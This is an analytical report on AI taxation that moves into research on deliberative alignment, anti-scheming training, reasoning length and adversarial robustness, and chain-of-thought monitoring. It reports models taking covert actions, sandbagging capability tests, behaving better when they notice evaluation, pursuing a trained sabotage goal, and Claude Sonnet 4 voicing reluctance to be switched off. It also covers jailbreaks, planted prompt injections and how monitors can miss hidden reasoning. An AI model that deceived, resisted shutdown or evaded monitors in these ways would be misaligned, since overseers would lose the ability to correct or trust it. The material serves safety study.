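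The norm rate would also weaken the incentive to use fewer tokens. If the tax on every run of a model is the amount due for an average run, the tax on a run of 50 million tokens is the same as on a run of 5,000.

Attackers could also avoid the tax by using open models. Cuban's plan exempts these models. The House bill would tax a company that deploys one only if it does so to reduce workforce costs, so a criminal gang with no staff to replace would owe nothing. Irwin and colleagues recognise the difficulty with models that companies host themselves, and suggest research into registers of advanced chips and into hardware that reports how it is used.

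The choice of base matters as much as the exemptions. Leaving aside the effect on reasoning that makes models safer, four possible bases compare as follows on the three tests for a proxy:

| Base | Does it rise with risk? | Can someone else check it? | Does avoiding it reduce risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Roughly, but it misses what long runs add | Yes, often before training starts | Partly: developers may train weaker models, or reach the same ability with better methods or more inference |
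| Inference FLOP | Roughly, for any one model, including its use inside the developer | Chip owners can measure the total but can't easily tell training from use | Partly: people may run models for less time, but developers may also train more and distil |
| Tokens | Less well, because a small model's token counts the same as a large one's | Easily for sales, but not for hidden reasoning or privately run models | Partly: runs may get shorter, but customers may also switch to larger models |
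| Revenue | Poorly, because an unreleased model earns nothing | Yes, from company accounts | Hardly: a developer can cut prices or give the model away |

Inference compute tracks how much a particular model can do on a particular job better than training compute does, but it does no better on the other two tests. Tokens are a cruder measure of the same activity, and their size isn't fixed. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that the House bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. If a developer redesigned its tokens so that each held twice as much text, the flat per-token tax owed on the same text would fall by half, though the model would be just as dangerous.

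The AI Daily Brief summarises David Friedman's similar criticism of Cuban's plan. The same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different languages. A tax set as a percentage of the bill largely avoids the problem of defining a token, at least when the customer pays by the token. It also taxes each token from an expensive model more, and expensive models are often more capable. But subscriptions and free services have no token bill, so someone would still have to estimate one.

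### Diamond's rule for a single rate

None of these tax bases separates an attacker's tokens from anyone else's, so an attacker and a student pay the same rate. *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (1973), by the economist Peter Diamond, derives the best single rate for this kind of situation. Diamond was studying congestion, where some users cause more of the problem than others but everyone pays the same price.

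The best charge is an average of the harms that different users cause, weighted by how strongly each user's demand responds to the price:

*t* = Σ *s h* / Σ *s*.

Here *h* is the harm a user causes with one more million tokens, *s* is how many million fewer tokens that user consumes when the price per million rises by $1, and the sums cover all users. A user who ignores the price has an *s* of zero and drops out of the formula, no matter how harmful that user is.

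Suppose customers use 10 billion tokens a month, and attackers account for 500 million of them. Attackers cause $100 of harm per million tokens, and the other customers cause none. If the price rises by $1 per million, the other customers cut their use by 990 million tokens and the attackers cut theirs by only 10 million. The best tax per million tokens is then

(990 × $0 + 10 × $100) / 1,000 = $1.

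Attackers cause $50,000 of harm a month, and the $1 tax prevents $1,000 of it, or 2%. A higher tax would prevent more harm, but the value of the lost use would rise by more than the harm prevented. Attackers use a twentieth of all tokens, so the average harm across all tokens is $5 per million. If people keep responding at the same rate, a tax of $5 prevents $5,000 of harm but also eliminates 5 billion tokens of use. Those tokens were worth $0 to $5 per million more than their price, or $2.50 more on average, so the loss is $12,500. If attackers don't respond to the price at all, the best tax is zero, even though they still do $50,000 of harm.

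The case for a tax is even weaker if some users are defenders. Suppose that people who use models to find and fix security flaws account for 50 million of the 990 million tokens, and that each million prevents $20 of harm. The tax then reduces protection by as much as it reduces harm from attackers (50 × $20 = 10 × $100), so the best tax is again zero.

The formula assumes that one person's demand doesn't depend on what others do. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of MIT teaching notes on Diamond's paper, gives an example with two drivers where it does. One driver cares about the toll and the other about congestion. A higher toll discourages the first driver, and the emptier road attracts the second. The best surcharge is zero, even though each driver slows the other down. Something similar could happen with hacking if a tax made defenders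 look for fewer flaws and attackers then found it easier to break in.

Nobody has measured how attackers respond to the price of tokens, so these numbers only illustrate the rule. But attackers who expect a large gain, or who aren't after money, probably respond much less than people who use AI for everyday work. A government could target the tax better by charging more for the models that attackers need most, but this still wouldn't deter attackers who ignore the price.

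### What an attack would owe

In AISI's hacking tests, a run with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A 10% levy would add $1 to the average run and at most $6 to the most expensive. Cuban's plan would add up to $25 if the run used its whole budget, and less if it stopped early. The following comparison also includes the median successful GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network:

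| Tax | Run of 50 million tokens costing $10 | Zero Energy run: 73.1 million tokens, $168 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of revenue (Amodei, or the House bill's starting rate) | $0.30 | $5.04 |
| 10% of the bill | $1.00 | $16.80 |
| 50 cents per million tokens (Cuban's upper limit) | $25.00 | $36.55 |

The flat charge is two and a half times the computing cost of the cheaper run, but only 22% of the computing cost of the Zero Energy run, which is the more alarming of the two.

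Neither kind of tax would deter a serious attacker. Suppose each run costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, so a successful break-in costs $100 on average. The 10% levy raises that to $110, and the flat charge to $350. Someone who expects to steal $5,000 would go ahead in either case. So would a hostile government that wanted to shut down a hospital network, because it isn't attacking for profit.

The flat charge might discourage cheap attacks in large numbers. If a criminal expects to make $15 from each of 10,000 small websites and spends $10 attacking each one, the profit is $5 per site. A 10% levy reduces the profit to $4, but a $25 charge turns it into a loss of $20. That would be a benefit, though it has little to do with catastrophic risk. It also depends on the criminal paying the tax, which they could avoid by downloading an exempt model or using someone else's account.

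### Falling prices

Any rate that seems right today could soon be wrong. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If hacking becomes cheaper at the same pace, the effect on a tax depends on whether each token gets cheaper or the job needs fewer tokens:

| | Tokens used | Cost before tax | Tax at 50 cents per million | Tax at 10% |
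|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 million | $10.00 | $25.00 | $1.00 |
| A year later, if tokens get cheaper | 50 million | $0.77 | $25.00 | $0.08 |
| A year later, if the job needs fewer tokens | 3.8 million | $0.77 | $1.92 | $0.08 |

The percentage levy falls to 8 cents either way, but the damage from a successful attack doesn't fall, and more people can afford to try. To keep the tax on the same attack at $1, the government would have to raise the rate to 130% after one year and 1,690% after two.

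If the saving comes from cheaper tokens, a flat charge per token stays the same but becomes 32 times the cost of the computing. Ordinary customers would then stop buying or switch to exempt models, and legislators would probably reduce the rate long before that. If the saving comes from using fewer tokens, the total charge falls too, as it would have in Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison.

Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens are a more stable tax base than FLOP. If a provider finds a way to write the same website with half the FLOP, a FLOP tax falls by half, even though the 1,000 tokens of code replace the same amount of human work. A flat charge per token would stay the same, but they propose a percentage of the customer's bill. If the provider passes on the saving by halving its price, that tax also falls by half.

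A flat charge also favours expensive models. If a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens and a leading one costs $10, a 50-cent charge raises the price of the first by 500% and of the second by 5%. This would encourage customers to switch to the more capable model, which a tax on risk should discourage.

### The economists' objections

Economists have mostly attacked the compute tax, which falls on chips, data centres or processing power. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, develops the point, arguing that businesses use computing to discover drugs, forecast the weather and detect fraud, so a tax on it raises the cost of these activities and the economy produces less. The argument relies on a 1971 result by Diamond and James Mirrlees, which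 holds that a government in need of revenue should generally tax what people consume and not what businesses use to produce it.

This is a strong objection to a compute tax meant to raise money, but not to charging for harm. A steelworks should pay for its smoke even though steel is useful, and Korinek and Lockwood themselves say that taxing harmful side effects can make an economy more efficient.

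Albrecht's next argument does apply to corrective taxes. Computing may bring benefits for which nobody pays, because firms learn from one another's work and new inventions build on AI. If one more unit of computing brought $3 of such benefits and $2 of expected harm, the right policy would be a $1 subsidy. Albrecht doesn't press the point far, and is sceptical of arguments that rest on mere assertion that AI is wonderful or will kill everyone. Supporters of a risk tax face the same problem, because nobody has reliable figures for the benefits or the harm. Their best reply is to tax only uses with unusually high expected harm, such as very long runs by the most capable models, and to exempt ordinary use.

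*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, warns that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and send investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide. If AI development moves abroad, the catastrophic risk is a bigger problem than the lost investment, because a dangerous model trained in another country threatens everyone just as much and American regulators can no longer inspect the work.

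Irwin and colleagues would charge the tax where the customer is, which makes it harder to escape by moving, since running the model in a low-tax country wouldn't help. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objected that Cuban's plan would burden American companies and make foreign models more attractive. A government could address this by taxing foreign providers' sales too. Luckey also objected that the government would have to build a system for tracking AI use. That objection is harder to answer, because a tax that also covered privately run models would need more tracking than Cuban's does.

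Economists also complain that the tax would raise little money. Albrecht quotes Korinek as saying that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money", without making much difference. Low revenue matters less for a corrective tax, which succeeds if people stop the harmful activity and leave nothing to tax. A small sum could also be useful for safety. Faivre and Cen list funding regulators as one of three reasons to tax AI, since governments often lack the money and expertise to oversee it. Even if a 3% levy deterred no attackers, it could pay for tests of the models they use.

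### Training, use or both

An earlier proposal to tax use, from Brian Slesinsky, was intended from the start to reduce danger. He suggested a small tax on each call to a language model, to discourage people from running models in a loop or letting them "think" while idle. He reasoned that a model is fairly safe while a person reads each answer and decides what to do next, and less safe when it runs by itself.

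Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, that a tax per call would fall on the wrong activity. He argued that using a finished model was cheap and useful and added little risk, while training ever larger models posed the greatest danger. A tax should therefore fall on training and rise faster than the model's size, data and compute. He thought a tax per call would make things worse, because developers would train the most powerful model they could to get more value from each taxed call. They might also avoid the tax by building the loop into a single call.

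That last prediction describes reasoning models quite well. A single call can now contain tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and a tax per call would be the same for it as for a one-word answer. Mowshowitz concluded that any additional tax on use should be proportional to compute, and inference scaling has since strengthened the case for this.

Inference scaling has also weakened the main objection, that use adds little extra risk. With a larger token budget, a model can complete hacking tasks that would take an expert 4 hours, up from 40 minutes. But most tokens still go to harmless work, and the extra danger depends on how capable the model is. The objection therefore still holds for most AI use, but not for long runs by capable models.

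A tax on use alone would also encourage more training. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation with Ord's rule of thumb, a developer who wants a fixed level of performance at the lowest cost would respond to a 10% inference tax by using about 5% less inference and 4% more training. A 100% tax would lead to about a third less inference and a third more training. If training and inference were taxed at the same rate, the developer would gain nothing by substituting one for the other, and could reduce the tax only by finding savings or accepting a weaker system.

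A perfect tax on use would make a training tax unnecessary for harm that customers cause, because developers would expect higher taxes on a more dangerous model to reduce its sales. But a tax on sales doesn't cover a developer's internal use, stolen copies or models that anyone can download. A tax on training applies before a model can be used, stolen or released, and its effect doesn't depend on whether attackers care about the price of tokens.

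Inference is therefore the more relevant tax base for the misuse of a finished model, provided that the rate varies with the model's ability, but it is not the better base for AI risk as a whole. Irwin and colleagues welcome a combination of token and FLOP taxes, mainly because FLOP may be easier to audit. For risk, the stronger reason to combine them is that training and inference increase each other's effect, and a tax on only one pushes developers towards the other. A combined tax would have to cover use by businesses and by developers themselves, which most current proposals leave out.

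## Deliberative alignment: whether longer reasoning makes models behave better

In December 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a training method in which models learn to reason about safety rules before they answer. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. If that reasoning makes models safer, it protects other people as well as the customer who pays for it, and a tax on use would discourage it.

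Discussions of the subject often merge three claims:

1. Training a model to reason about safety rules makes it behave better.
2. A model behaves better if it reasons before answering than if it answers at once.
3. A model behaves better still if it reasons for longer.

A tax on use mainly affects the last two, because the developer finishes the training before any customer pays for tokens. The evidence for better behavior is strongest for the training and weakest for longer reasoning.

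### Teaching a model the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why models still help with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. They have to respond instantly, and they learn the rules only indirectly. A developer might use a rule against helping people hide from the police to label thousands of answers as good or bad, but the model would see only the labels and have to guess the rule.

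Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules, in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives a model a safety-related request together with the relevant rules, so that the chain of thought refers to them. Another model that can see the rules scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. The model has to learn to recall the rules, because the prompt no longer contains them.
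4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a scoring model that can see the rules rewards good answers.

Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand. In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a request for payment methods that the police can't trace. o1 refuses after using its chain of thought to work out what the message means, identify the user's attempt to trick it, and recall the rule against helping people break the law.

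A developer could instead include the rules in every prompt. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) points out that this makes prompts long and slow to process, and that the model may still miss the relevant rule. It would also be expensive under a tax on all tokens processed. If the rules took up 5,000 tokens, the developer would pay tax on them with every call. Deliberative alignment moves that cost into training, although the model still has to write out its reasoning each time.

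OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tests, StrongREJECT and XSTest. StrongREJECT combines harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Both tests are needed because a model could do well on StrongREJECT by refusing everything and on XSTest by refusing nothing. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than the other models on both.

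That is a good result for o1, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in its general reasoning training, its safety training and the number of tokens it uses per answer.

### Training against covert actions

A later experiment better isolates the effect of the training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. As a measurable stand-in, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

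The researchers wrote a short set of rules that forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and requires the model to report violations and to alert a person if it can't comply. They then used deliberative alignment to teach these rules to versions of o3 and o4-mini. According to the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, they started from the versions that customers were already using, which had been through plenty of reasoning and safety training. The models therefore already reasoned before answering, and the experiment mainly changed what they had learned to reason about.

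The researchers trained the models on a narrow set of situations and tested them on 26 different evaluations, which covered more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The models may have behaved better partly because they noticed they were being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate at which their reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. o3 took more covert actions when the researchers removed such remarks from its reasoning and fewer when they inserted them.

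On these figures, if every additional remark prevented one covert action, the remarks would explain roughly 2 points of o3's 12.6-percentage-point fall in covert actions, but more than half of o4-mini's 8.4-point fall. Recognising a test could have a larger effect than this, since a model may do so without writing it down.

OpenAI also tested the training on conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, where a typical deception is claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the fall of about half is probably a better guide to everyday use than the thirtyfold one.

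Apollo Research also tested how robust the anti-scheming training was. Further training in skills such as programming raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. In another experiment, the researchers trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor before giving it the anti-scheming training. This mostly suppressed the goal, but when they searched further, they still found cases where the model pursued it. They didn't test a model that tries to resist the training, which would be a harder case.

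General reasoning ability doesn't have the same effect and can undo earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful questions, while a version that other researchers had trained to reason gave harmful answers to 60.4%. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) found that two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 with strong general reasoning did much worse on safety tasks than models trained specifically to reason about safety.

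Huang and colleagues then tried to repair the reasoning model with 1,000 safety examples. Examples with long reasoning cut the share of harmful answers to 30.8%, and examples with a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal cut it to 0.8%. But the short examples reduced average accuracy on mathematics and science tests from 63% to 32%, below that of the original model, while the long ones reduced it only to 56%. The "safety tax" in the paper's title is this loss of ability, not a payment to a government. The long examples barely helped two other reasoning models. The share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1% in one and rose from 29.5% to 30.5% in the other.

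Versions of the method that use fewer resources therefore don't reliably reproduce OpenAI's results. But training o3 and o4-mini on the rules did help, even after a generous allowance for the models recognizing that they were being tested.

### Whether the reasoning changes the decision

A model trained this way might still decide before it starts reasoning whether to refuse, and then write out a justification. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) looked for this in four open models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

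Researchers recorded the numbers inside each model as it produced the first token of its reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether the final answer would be a refusal. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant answer. The classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance, so the information was in the model's internal state rather than the text.

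Early prediction alone doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless, because many requests are obviously harmless or obviously harmful, and a person could also predict those answers at once. Ri and colleagues therefore tested whether the reasoning could change the outcome. They cut chains of thought off after the first 20%, generated eight final answers from each, and found that the answers nearly always agreed. On average, the answers varied less than they would if one in 18 differed from the rest. Forcing the models to continue past their usual stopping point didn't change this.

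They also turned thinking on and off and compared 32 answers per request in each condition. Between 70% and 97% of requests got the same majority decision either way. With thinking on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. No model got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The text of the reasoning can be misleading about this. In 15% to 34% of chains, the reasoning switched at least once between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply. Most of these switches, 71% to 92% depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on the answer, but the rest nearly always moved it in the direction the text suggested. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found a similar pattern in four reasoning models: the reasoning either stayed safe throughout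 or became harmful and rarely recovered.

Ri and colleagues also tested safety training methods on the four models. STAR-1, the closest to deliberative alignment, uses about 1,000 examples of reasoning based on written policies. It cut Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised its refusal of harmless ones from 6.0% to 45.5%. But it raised GPT-OSS's compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7% and cut its refusal of harmless ones from 44.9% to 14.8%.

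These results seriously challenge the idea that reasoning leads models to safer decisions, but they come from fairly small models and cover only the choice between refusing and complying. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on both kinds of request, whereas turning thinking on did not improve any of Ri and colleagues' four models on both. Larger models may use their reasoning better, or o1's advantage may come from its training. To settle this, researchers would need to run the same test, with thinking on and off, on a leading model.

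*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models were less likely to deceive when they reasoned first, and that continued reasoning made them more honest still. But the content of the reasoning didn't fully explain the effect. Automated raters that read the chains did no better than chance at predicting which ones would end in a deceptive recommendation. The paper's explanation is that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so almost any disturbance, including the act of reasoning, tends to push the model back towards honesty. If that is right, reasoning can make a model more honest even when the argument it produces is no help.

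### Attacks at different levels of reasoning

The best evidence that longer reasoning helps comes from OpenAI's experiments on adversarial robustness, which is a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned and how much effort the attacker made, and measured how often the attack succeeded. They did not train the models against these attacks, so any improvement came from the additional reasoning.

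Many of the tasks were artificial so that success would be easy to judge. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker who controlled part of the prompt tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained instructions planted by an attacker. On both, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero in most settings as the model reasoned longer. Resistance to a set of 35 known jailbreaks also rose almost steadily.

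Larger training runs hadn't produced the same benefit. Zaremba and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with more pre-training compute were, if anything, easier to jailbreak. Inference compute may therefore improve some kinds of safety that training compute alone doesn't.

OpenAI also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels:

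| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An attacker needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. If attempts are independent, the chance of success per attempt fell from about 9% to 4.4%, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts fell from about 85% to 60%. That would slow an attacker, especially if the developer blocks accounts after repeated attempts, but it wouldn't stop a patient one. With only 20 successes per level, chance could easily move each average by a fifth, so the small differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 are weak evidence of a real effect.

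Longer reasoning didn't help when the rules were unclear. Some information is harmful in one context and harmless in another, and an automated attacker soon found wordings for which a helpful answer didn't clearly break OpenAI's policy. The attacker's success rate stayed about the same however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but still can't fix a law that has loopholes.

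A little extra reasoning can even help the attacker at first. For example, a model must be able to work out the correct answer before it can give one seven times too large. At most levels, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops in these cases.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same basic result in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when they assumed that the attacker could also see the chain of thought, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A likely reason is that a longer chain has more places where harmful information can appear, even if the model refuses in its final answer. Services that hide the reasoning from customers avoid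 this problem, but people who run an open model themselves can read all of its reasoning.

The benefit also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference compute adds more robustness to models already trained to resist attacks, and suggests that even light training on attacked data would increase this gain. Training and inference therefore reinforce each other in defence, much as AISI found they do in hacking.

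### Where longer reasoning makes no difference or does harm

Attack resistance is only one part of good behaviour. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to make models worse. In one, the model has to say how many fruits a person has if they have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant mathematics inserted into the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. The model often tried to use all the information in the prompt, including the parts that didn't matter.

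They also ran 15 safety-related tests. The clearest change was in a set of questions about whether the model would accept being switched off:

| Model | Acceptance with short or no reasoning | Acceptance with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| OpenAI o3 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 71% | about 72% |

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having a sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of about 16,000 tokens, it often expressed reluctance to stop operating, while doubting whether the preference was real. These are multiple-choice answers about a hypothetical situation, so they are weak evidence of what the model would do if someone tried to switch it off. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

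Some of the worst results in the study have another possible explanation, which is that a model may write more because it is already confused. In that case, making it stop sooner wouldn't help. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the counting task fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers to the same question, but it didn't show the same fall when Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves. The same doubt applies to the unusually long chains in OpenAI's experiments. Opus 4's decline is more convincing because it also appeared when the researchers controlled the budget.

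Tests from 2026 that vary the reasoning setting give equally mixed results:

- *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) measured how far an instruction to pursue profit distorted models' decisions. For o4-mini the effect was about 20 percentage points at low and default effort but only 3 at high effort. Models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment did so at every setting. The test was small, with ten trials per condition.
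- *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) tested whether slanted prompts could push models towards one-sided answers. High effort made no systematic difference compared with medium effort.
- *RT-Safe* (2026) had eight models steer through surroundings that kept changing while they reasoned. One of them, Sol, had a collision count of 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium effort and 31.5 at high effort.

The driving result is easy to explain, since a model that thinks for too long reacts too late. The other results fit the pattern in OpenAI's experiments. Longer reasoning helps when a model would otherwise apply a clear rule carelessly, as o4-mini apparently did under pressure to make money. It helps little when the model already gets the answer right or when the question has no clear rule.

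### Which reasoning a tax would put at risk

The human attack tests suggest that a small cut in reasoning would do less damage than a large one. Prompts that had worked at other reasoning levels succeeded about 20% of the time at each of the top three levels, but 36% at the lowest. If a customer with a fixed budget bought 9% fewer tokens because of a 10% tax, the loss of protection would probably be too small to notice. A developer who responded by making minimal reasoning the default could lose much more protection.

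Attackers already try to make models reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found that this sometimes worked on o1-mini and made it easier to fool. A developer who cut reasoning to save tax would give every attacker the same advantage without any effort.

The effect of shorter reasoning on the gains from the anti-scheming training is harder to predict. Both o3 and o4-mini reasoned before they acted, with or without that training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the thirtyfold fall would remain if a developer shortened the reasoning. In some of the remaining failures, the models took covert actions without considering the rules, which is a reason for caution about giving them less room to consider them.

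Other safety methods use far more tokens than a single chain of thought. Pathmanathan and Huang trained small models on the safety reasoning of larger ones and found that the small models kept some of their old unsafe behaviour. However, when a model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request, most of its other possible answers were often safe. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight answers and chose the one for which the model's internal state least resembled that of the model before safety training. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test, but made the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary questions. Choosing the answer the model was most confident in made attacks more successful. Eight answers take roughly eight times as many tokens as one, so the amount owed under a per-token tax would also be about eight times as high.

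Diamond's formula for the best single tax can account for this, because tokens that prevent harm enter it as negative harm. Suppose a company's email assistant uses 1,000 tokens to check whether an instruction comes from its user or from an attacker, and this prevents an average of 2 cents of losses to people outside the company. Those tokens should receive a subsidy of 2 cents, even if a long hacking run should be taxed. In practice, the assistant would check the instruction and plan its reply in the same chain of thought, and the bill would show only the total.

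## OpenAI's monitorability studies and GPT-6 Astra: reasoning that people can read

A chain of thought can show people that a model is behaving badly, even when it doesn't make the model behave better. Developers commonly use one AI model, called a monitor, to check what another model does and read what it writes while reasoning. A tax that discouraged long reasoning would leave monitors with less to read. But since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, researchers have had reason to doubt that models will keep writing their reasoning down.

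### What actions leave out

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can write a computer virus, and the model gives a wrong answer. The model may be unable to do it, or it may have failed deliberately because developers restrict models that pass such tests. The developer can't tell which from the answer alone, but the chain of thought might contain the right answer, followed by a decision to give a different one.

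UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning is useful evidence partly because models need it for long calculations. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can complete before it produces the next token. To go beyond that limit, it has to write down intermediate results and continue from them, and a monitor can read those results.

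*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that the contents of a chain of thought depend on the pressures applied during training. OpenAI says that it rewards its reasoning models for their final answers and doesn't punish them for what they write beforehand, so training does little to teach them to hide anything there. But a chain of thought is not a full record of what happens inside a model. A model may solve an easy problem without writing anything, or write down only some of what affected its answer.

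In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for protecting this evidence. The group included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They accepted that monitors would miss some misbehaviour, but wanted developers to invest in monitoring and to consider how their other decisions might make it harder.

### Three kinds of test

In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, to measure how much a monitor can learn. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) divides them into three kinds:

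| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question | Whether the change affected the model's behaviour |
| Process | Choose a problem that has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Choose a task where they can reliably check the result for some property, such as cheating on a programming problem | Whether the result has that property |

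Some of the tests involve no misbehaviour, which is useful because a well-behaved model produces few bad actions for a monitor to find. But nobody knows how well a harmless test predicts a monitor's success in a real emergency.

OpenAI scores the monitors with g-mean², which *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property it is meant to detect, and the true negative rate is how often it leaves other cases unflagged. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

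Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have chosen it anyway. The same paper sets out the calculation. If a model gives the hinted answer with probability *p*₁ when the hint is present and *p*₀ when it is absent, the hint caused at least a fraction

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags a fraction *F* of them, its true positive rate is *F*/*R*, up to a maximum of 1.

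Suppose the hint raises the share of hinted answers from 20% to 60%. Then *R* is 40/60, or two thirds. If the monitor flags half the hinted answers, its true positive rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75. If it also clears 90% of the responses it should clear, both with and without the hint, it scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

The adjustment can overstate a monitor's performance because the researchers can't tell which answers the hint caused. A monitor that flags enough answers gets full credit, even if it flags the wrong ones.

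### Longer chains are usually easier to monitor

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. The evidence for this is stronger because OpenAI set the reasoning effort itself, rather than comparing chains that happened to be long or short.

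Monitors did very badly on Scruples, a test of whether they can detect a model adjusting its answer to please the user. An average over many tests can therefore hide a kind of misbehaviour that the reasoning seldom reveals.

The effect of length is large enough that other evaluators now allow for it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the metric in April with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used them to compare a new model, Beam, with the open model GLM-5.3-Flash at similar output lengths, because the wordier model might otherwise have seemed more transparent just because it wrote more. Beam scored higher on a test of whether models exploit a planted answer, but the margins of error were wide.

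OpenAI also tried asking models a follow-up question after they answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used the hint. On average, this made four of its reasoning models easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort. The models' reasoning about the follow-up question was more useful to monitors than their replies. The results are preliminary, but the method is attractive because a developer pays for the extra tokens only when an answer needs closer inspection.

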